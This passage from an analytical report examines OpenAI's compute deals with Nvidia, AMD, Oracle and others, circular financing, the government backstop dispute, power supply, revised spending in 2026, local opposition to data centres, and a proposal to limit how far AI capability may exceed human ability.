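| Oracle | 4.5 GW, about $300 billion | About five years | OpenAI pays for cloud computing | Contract |
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW | No end date; first gigawatt in the second half of 2026 | OpenAI pays for chips; Nvidia invests up to $100 billion in OpenAI | Letter of intent |
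| AMD | 6 GW | Several years from the second half of 2026 | OpenAI pays for chips; AMD gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares | Definitive agreement |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | Second half of 2026 to the end of 2029 | OpenAI pays for chips of its own design and for networking | Term sheet for the full systems |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed | OpenAI pays for cloud computing | Contract |
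| Amazon | $38 billion | Seven years | OpenAI pays for cloud computing | Contract |

Adding up the gigawatts in OpenAI's deals would give a misleading total, because a chip deal and a cloud deal can cover the same data centre. In late 2025 OpenAI was still getting its Nvidia chips through Microsoft and Oracle, so part of what it paid them was for Nvidia hardware.

The deals also differ in how firmly they bind OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced the Nvidia deal as a letter of intent, with details to follow "in the coming weeks". Ten weeks later, on 2 December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Roytburg, 2025). AMD did have a definitive agreement with OpenAI, but the announcement of that deal mentioned no penalty if OpenAI bought less than 6 GW (OpenAI, 2025).

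### How a supplier finances its own customer

Under the letter of intent, Nvidia would invest in OpenAI as each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems went into service. If the installments were equal, each would be $10 billion. If a gigawatt site costs $50 billion, that would cover a fifth of it, and OpenAI and its partners would have to find the other $40 billion. Much of the $50 billion would go back to Nvidia for chips. Nvidia would also get non-voting shares in OpenAI, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Analysts estimated that the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue, five times what it would invest.

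Instead of cash, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI could buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. It earns the shares in stages by deploying AMD chips, provided that AMD's share price also reaches certain targets, the highest of which is $600.

At $600 each, the shares would be worth $96 billion. Tom's Hardware estimated that the chip order might be worth more than $60 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. At that price, OpenAI would receive shares worth more than it spent on chips. At $20 billion per gigawatt, the shares would cover 80% of the order. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company, but they might not mind if the share price had roughly tripled.

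Critics called such deals circular because a supplier's own money comes back to it as sales, which can make demand look stronger than it is. According to The Express Tribune's *Trillion-dollar vision for AI age* (2025), they feared the Nvidia arrangement would exaggerate growth and feed a bubble. The arrangement also concentrates risk, because if ChatGPT's sales disappointed, Nvidia would lose both a large customer and the value of its investment.

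Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, criticized the "circular spending arrangements" in a letter to Altman. But Warren (2026) treated the Nvidia deal as an agreed purchase that Nvidia would fund "in large part". Nobody had signed a purchase agreement, and Nvidia's funding would cover only a fifth of the cost.

Kress replied that Nvidia's sales outlook did not rely on the deal. The company expected about $500 billion of demand for its two newest generations of chips in 2025 and 2026, excluding the new OpenAI agreement. That is a good answer about the letter of intent, but OpenAI's purchases through cloud companies were a separate source of demand.

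Altman's defence was that the whole industry has to expand at once. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he listed electricity, buildings, power equipment, chip factories, and customers to pay for it all. As in the 2024 chip plan, suppliers want a committed buyer before they expand, and the buyer can't grow without the chips. Giving suppliers a stake in OpenAI, or OpenAI a stake in a supplier, gives both sides a reason to commit first.

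This explains why the companies structured the deals as they did, but not where the money will come from. Asked who would pay, Altman said, "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it", and added that OpenAI would help its partners with financing until then. Circular financing is harmless as a temporary measure if customers outside these companies eventually pay more for AI than it costs to supply, but if they don't, the suppliers will have paid for part of their own sales.

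Lenders were also exposed, as OpenAI's partners had $96 billion of debt by late November, according to *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025). Little of this debt appeared in OpenAI's own accounts.

### $1.4 trillion against $20 billion a year

The $1.4 trillion figure Altman gave in October included the deals with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, Oracle and others. Some of that money was under contract, and some, like the Nvidia part, was not. Outsiders could not easily reproduce the total. Tunguz added up the deals and got $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035, but he had to guess the length of the Microsoft contract.

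Brad Gerstner, founder of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, asked Altman on a podcast posted on 31 October how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could make such commitments. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied, according to Ma (2025).

Altman gave a fuller answer on X on 6 November, which CIOL (2025) quoted at length. He said that the commitments ran over eight years and that OpenAI would end 2025 with annualised revenue above $20 billion. He expected revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Annualised revenue is the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, so a fast-growing company can have annualised revenue of $20 billion and still take in only $13 billion over the calendar year. Friar confirmed in January that OpenAI had passed $20 billion in annualised revenue.

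Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue. But the payments would start much lower. Tunguz estimates that OpenAI will pay Microsoft $10 billion in 2028 and $60 billion in 2030.

Warren compared the total with OpenAI's projections. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, or $1.1 trillion by the end of 2033, and found a gap of $300 billion. Her sum leaves out 2026 and 2027, for which OpenAI projected another $90 billion, and assumes no growth after 2030. But she also assumed that all revenue could go to compute, although OpenAI has to pay staff and other costs. The gap could easily be larger or smaller than $300 billion. OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and a profit by 2030, according to documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Smith (2025)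 described.

Altman said the new revenue would come from business customers, consumer devices, robotics, scientific discovery and selling compute to others as an "AI cloud". Selling compute was a recent idea. In the October interview with Andreessen Horowitz, he had said OpenAI had no current plan to sell its infrastructure.

Altman wrote that OpenAI should build so much so soon because data centres take years to complete and the company was already limiting use and delaying features. He thought a shortage of compute was more likely than a surplus and would harm the company more. The limits show that people wanted more AI than OpenAI could supply at 2025 prices, but they are weak evidence of how much revenue more capacity would bring, because many ChatGPT users pay nothing. A large enough surplus could also bankrupt OpenAI, which would be worse than the slower growth caused by a shortage.

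### The government backstop

Friar caused a public dispute on 5 November when she said in a Wall Street Journal interview that the US government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" to make chip financing possible. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

A backstop is a promise by a third party to cover a lender's losses if a borrower cannot pay. Suppose a lender would charge 9% on a risky $10 billion loan but only 5% with a government guarantee. The guarantee saves the borrower $400 million a year in interest, and taxpayers take on the risk that justified the higher rate.

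Within hours, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", ITPro reported. She said she had meant that government and the private sector should both help build industrial capacity. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place.

The next day, Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He argued that governments should not pick winners and that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. But he thought governments might build and own AI infrastructure themselves, as long as they also kept the profits, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). He said the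 only loan guarantees OpenAI had discussed were for chip factories in the United States.

Critics, including the AI commentator Gary Marcus, pointed to OpenAI's 27 October letter to the White House, in which the company asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment. It also asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. Altman answered that these proposals were for the whole industry. The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) argued that industry-wide support would still move risk to the public, and that a company as dominant as OpenAI would probably gain the most.

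Altman's denial was accurate as worded, since nobody produced a request for guarantees on OpenAI's own data centres. But the tax credit for those data centres would be a subsidy, even if it is not a bailout. It would come to about $16 billion per gigawatt if the full $47 billion cost qualified. The owner of the site, such as Oracle, would receive the credit first and could pass some of it on in lower prices.

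It is hard to say whether a government would let OpenAI fail. Albergotti (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that no technology company is "too big to fail" in the way that banks were. This is persuasive about ChatGPT, whose users could switch to a rival in minutes, but less so about the partners who had borrowed to build for OpenAI. Altman had told the economist Tyler Cowen on 17 October that once something becomes "sufficiently huge", the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", but that he did not want it writing insurance policies for AI companies (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025).

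### Where the electricity would come from

Cowen also asked why the industry did not simply make more GPUs. "Because we need to make more electrons," Altman said. OpenAI had made the same case to the US government that September. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) warned of an "Electron Gap" with China, which had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. Much of the Chinese addition was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their full capacity, but China was still building faster than the United States.

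Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, doubted that nuclear power, Altman's favoured source, could arrive in time. He told Fortune in September that, as far as he knew, the US could add less than a gigawatt of it before 2030. OpenAI's announced projects came to 17 GW by Fortune's count, and Chien said "the numbers just don't match up". He expected wind, solar, gas and storage to meet most of the demand. Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell University, saw little spare capacity of any kind in the short term.

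In his October interviews, Altman largely agreed about the timing. He told Cowen that natural gas was the most likely short-term source and that fusion and solar would dominate in the long run. In his interview with Andreessen Horowitz, he named nuclear power, including small fission reactors as well as fusion, and solar with storage. He thought that how quickly nuclear power arrived would depend on its price. He told Cowen that it would spread very fast at a tenth of the price of gas, but that public resistance might hold it back if it cost the same.

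Chien's objection therefore barely affects the plans for the next few years, which did not rely on new reactors. It is a stronger objection to Altman's claim at Davos that AI needed an energy breakthrough. Less than two years after making that claim, he was proposing to start with gas, which does not require a breakthrough.

Gas could not meet the larger goal, though. A Taipei Times (2025) column calculated that even if the pace of adding gas turbines doubled immediately, they would supply only 200 GW in eight years, and other AI companies would be competing for them. The column put the cost of the turbines at $450 billion, less than 4% of the $12.5 trillion estimate for 250 GW. Manufacturing speed is a much bigger obstacle than price.

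Power plants are a safer investment than chips. Altman told Cowen he worried that the industry was "chasing a dead-end paradigm" and might have to switch to something like optical computing, which uses light. The industry would then have to replace almost everything except the energy supply. But gas plants that outlast the chips keep emitting carbon dioxide. Chien said technology companies had promised clean data centres but probably could not deliver them because AI was growing so fast.

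## Revised spending, new sites and local opposition in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, which looked like a retreat from the $1.4 trillion of commitments Altman had announced the previous October. The figure soon rose, and in July the Wall Street Journal reported a projection of about $750 billion. OpenAI gave a figure of $856 billion in a presentation it prepared that month for a computing deal, the Financial Times reported in September. Stan (2026) compared that figure with the February target in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

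### Why the totals differ

OpenAI also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). These totals cover different periods and kinds of spending.

| Amount | Reported | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | October 2025 | Commitments for about 30 GW, some of them not yet contracts | Eight years |
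| About $600 billion | February 2026 | Target for compute spending | To 2030 |
| About $665 billion | June 2026 | Purchase commitments, mostly for compute | Long-term deals |
| About $750 billion | July 2026 | Projected spending on computing power | To 2030 |
| About $856 billion | September 2026 | Projected spending on compute and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 |

The different end dates alone could explain the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, so OpenAI could have announced the February target without cancelling anything. If its payments started at $50 billion in 2026 and rose in equal steps to $300 billion in 2033, they would total $1.4 trillion, but only $607 billion would be due by the end of 2030.

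The rise between February and July is more informative, because both figures run to 2030. The Journal attributed the increase to new agreements with cloud providers, in a passage excerpted by OODA Loop. It also reported that this spending had caused tension between Altman and Friar. Stan cautions that the July presentation included infrastructure, which the February target may have left out, so part of the 43% increase may come from a change of definition. The Journal's figure, for computing power alone, was still 25% above February's.

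Over the same period, OpenAI lowered its forecast of cash burn for 2026 to 2030, from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion by July. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. If OpenAI built a $50 billion site itself in 2028, it would have spent the full amount by the end of 2030. If a partner built the site and charged OpenAI $10 billion a year from 2029, OpenAI would have paid only $20 billion by then. OpenAI already relies mostly on partners in this way. It had no debt at the end of March and had made just $46 million of capital investments in the quarter, as Dina reported from The Information's review of its accounts.

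The forecast also depends heavily on revenue, which the July presentation put at roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew steadily between those years, OpenAI would take in about $760 billion over the five years, enough to pay for most of the compute. If revenue were 10% lower every year and costs stayed the same, cash burn would grow by $76 billion, nearly three times the improvement since May. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than previously signalled, according to Mark (2026), in *SoftBank pulls the plug on Lordstown’s giant data center dream*.

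### The Nvidia deal and the abandoned sites

Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI never became a contract. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei on 1 February that "it was never a commitment" and that the company would invest one step at a time (Fortune, 2026). Later that month the companies replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares by Nvidia, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

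OpenAI also gave up several sites that spring. Its talks with Oracle about expanding Abilene had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). OpenAI then halted Stargate UK because of energy costs and regulation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. It also never signed an agreement for Stargate Norway, a planned 230 MW site inside the Arctic Circle that was to hold more than 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. In *OpenAI pulls out of Stargate Norway, hands data center off to Microsoft*, Keegan counted this as the third such retreat. By October, SoftBank had abandoned its large data centre project in Lordstown, Ohio, one of the five sites announced with Stargate's expansion in September 2025.

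These retreats are poor evidence that AI companies had too much compute, because Microsoft wanted the capacity OpenAI gave up. Microsoft, which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI according to Fortune (2026), took over the expansion site at Abilene. In Norway, it agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips at a campus where it had already committed $6.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). The cancellations do show that announcing a Stargate site was not a commitment to build it.

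OpenAI was also adding larger projects. In July it announced its first data centre as lead developer and designer, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026). The site, in Effingham County, Georgia, has a contract for 3.2 GW of electricity to be supplied between 2028 and 2032, and OpenAI has committed $20 billion to it (Shopifreaks' *OpenAI raises its projected compute spending to $750B through 2030* (2026)). That is about $6 billion per gigawatt, far too little to fill the site with chips.

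### Revenue per gigawatt

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, January 2026) gives the figures behind Altman's claim that compute is the key to increasing revenue. The last column below divides the revenue figures by the compute figures.

| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
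| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | More than $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Friar concludes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. The ratio is very steady, but three years of data from one company cannot show whether compute caused the growth. Growing sales also helped OpenAI get more compute, by giving it money to spend and making investors and cloud companies more willing to back it. Better models could have raised both sales and compute. Some of the compute also went to research, which brings in no revenue until it leads to a product.

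A delayed data centre would better test whether compute limits sales. If sales slowed when expected chips failed to arrive, and recovered once the chips came, compute would probably be the limit. Friar herself writes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage, and at those times more chips would not have increased sales.

Anthropic, a rival AI company, appears to earn much more than OpenAI from the same amount of power. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes an industry speaker who put Anthropic's revenue as high as $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt, against a compute cost of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. The revenue figure may count only the chips that serve customers, while Friar's includes research, so the real gap is probably smaller than fivefold. Still, revenue per megawatt clearly depends a lot on what a company sells and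 to whom.

Friar roughly estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to build. Over an assumed five-year life, that is $10 billion a year, which uses up all the revenue from a gigawatt at 2025 ratios before OpenAI pays for interest, electricity or staff. Building faster at those ratios would only have increased the losses. The July forecast of $350 billion in revenue in 2030 depends on earning more per gigawatt. At $10 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would need 35 GW, more than the 30 GW in Altman's October 2025 total. With 20 GW, each gigawatt would have to earn $17.5 billion.

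### Capacity secured and capacity running

In April OpenAI said it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. That is about a quarter of a gigawatt a week, or a quarter of the pace Altman had called for in "Abundant Intelligence". But Altman had proposed a factory that would produce working data centres, while OpenAI was counting capacity it had secured, much of it not yet built.

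Far less capacity was running. Friar's figure of 1.9 GW for 2025 comes from the company itself and is below the 2.4 GW on Nvidia chips that OpenAI had expected to have by the end of that year. According to Epoch AI's independent, satellite-based estimates, operating capacity at Abilene rose by 618 MW between late December 2025 and 1 November 2026. Adding that increase to Friar's figure gives about 2.5 GW, assuming that OpenAI gave up no older capacity and that the two sources measure power in the same way. The true number is probably higher, because other suppliers were also adding capacity. Amazon, for example, aimed to have all the capacity in its $38 billion deal online by the end of 2026, according to Tunguz.

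Even with full access to the sites, outsiders would have to decide which chips to count as OpenAI's. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers and shares the revenue with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether the chips used for these sales belong in the developer's total. By any of these counts, OpenAI had secured several times as much capacity as it was running.

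### The Ohio lease

On 17 August, OpenAI (2026) announced the largest single addition, a 20-year lease on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the campus, which is to have about 8 GW of computing equipment. The first 800 MW is due in 2028 and will mostly use existing power infrastructure. Construction is to continue until 2032.

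The rest needs new power plants, including gas plants, and new transmission lines. The plan calls for at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). SB Energy intends to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 8 GW of data centres would cost around $400 billion, so the power plant and lines would add less than 10% to the cost, but 90% of the campus can't open until they are ready.

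OpenAI will start paying only when finished capacity becomes available. This protects it if construction runs late and pushes much of the cost past 2030, so spending totals that end that year would leave it out. Until then, someone else has to bear the risk. A lender to SB Energy would worry that OpenAI might be unable to keep paying for 20 years, and few other tenants could use a campus this large.

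Nvidia has taken on part of that risk. It is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing the value of the site, up to $105 billion. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* reported that the first phase covers 4.25 GW, with an option for Nvidia to support another 3.8 GW. The guarantee applies only if OpenAI fails to pay or becomes insolvent in specified ways, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. If SB Energy then found no other tenant and had to sell the site for less than its guaranteed value, Nvidia would pay the difference.

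This is close to the backstop Friar had described in November 2025, except that it comes from a chipmaker instead of the government. It makes sense for Nvidia because the campus will use only Nvidia's chips, potentially hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. But if OpenAI could not pay its rent, the most likely reason would be weak demand for AI, so Nvidia would probably have to pay when its own chip sales were also suffering and the site was harder to sell. The possible loss is about as large as the $100 billion investment in OpenAI that Nvidia had dropped six months earlier.

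The lease is signed, but most of the 8 GW of capacity is still uncertain. OpenAI says that development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

### Local opposition

By the summer, finding places to build had become a political problem. New York enacted the first statewide moratorium on data centres, and a Republican senator from Kansas told Semafor that his constituents were "on fire" against them. In a Politico poll, more Americans opposed having a data centre nearby than supported it, the reverse of six months earlier.

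On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data centre construction, and voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure projects (Deutscher, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, 2026). The ballot measures are clearer evidence of opposition to the projects, since people choose a party for many reasons. OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

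Two days after the election, OpenAI published a set of pledges. It repeated its promise to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, and added financial assurances to protect other customers if a project is late or cancelled. Without such protection, a utility might build a power line for a data centre that never opens and recover the cost from households. OpenAI's record that spring gave reason to worry about this.

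OpenAI also pledged not to ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, except to protect narrow categories of information such as security details and trade secrets. It will publish its construction plans and noise projections before building. These commitments address a common complaint that residents learn about a project only after officials have negotiated it.

OpenAI should lose little computing by cutting power use at peak times. If a 1 GW data centre reduced its draw by a quarter for 50 hours a year, it would lose about 0.14% of its annual computing and free 250 MW for the grid when power was most needed. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* had already proposed running AI campuses as "flexible loads".

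OpenAI wants lawmakers to make some of these practices mandatory for AI companies, including paying for electricity and limiting secrecy agreements. That would make the promises enforceable and stop competitors from gaining an advantage by ignoring them. But the pledges are mostly about who pays and who is informed. They don't give residents the power to refuse a data centre, as a moratorium does, or deal with emissions from new gas plants.

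### Altman's 2026 case and the proposed capability limits

Altman continued to argue that compute would remain scarce, both at the asset manager BlackRock's summit in March and on podcasts in July and October. He also said that chip and memory makers were too cautious to expand and that robots would build data centres.

OpenAI's changes of plan make the chipmakers' caution easier to understand. Friar praised OpenAI's contracts for their flexibility and for not "locking in more of the future than the market has earned". That flexibility is prudent for OpenAI but risky for its suppliers, because OpenAI can change its mind. In July she wrote for OpenAI that the objective was "not to build the most infrastructure" but to add the right capacity at the right time, reasoning that chipmakers could also apply to their factories.

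Robots might speed up construction, but developers would still need permits and a town's agreement to accept a data centre. Robots could even make that agreement harder to win, because OpenAI promotes the Ohio project partly by promising 35,000 construction jobs, compared with 2,500 long-term jobs running the site.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, a proposal that might seem at odds with Altman's campaign for more computing power. A company wishing to pass a limit would first have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

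The proposal limits capability rather than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Because training with more compute predictably lowers perplexity, a limit would indirectly restrict how much compute a company could usefully put into training models to predict text. But a company with better algorithms would reach the limit with less compute, and the limit would not restrict how many chips companies used to serve their existing models.

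Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so the limit might change what data centres do without reducing demand for them.

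Altman's two positions are compatible if new data centres are meant to give more people access to AI, since a billion users could need far more compute even if the best model never improved. The positions are harder to reconcile if the data centres are meant for building better models. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would not expand so aggressively with only its current model, so a limit that lasted for years would weaken the financial case for leases like the one in Ohio. Once those buildings were finished, OpenAI would owe rent on them even if the limit remained, which would give it a strong reason to argue that its safeguards were good enough to proceed.

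A long limit would also revive the compute overhang that Altman warned about in 2023. If companies kept adding chips while a limit held their models back, they could scale up very quickly once it was lifted or if one of them broke the agreement. Raising the limits in small steps would reduce that danger, provided companies had time to study the models at each step and could not skip ahead. A limit on compute would address the overhang more directly, but Altman and Brockman did not propose one.
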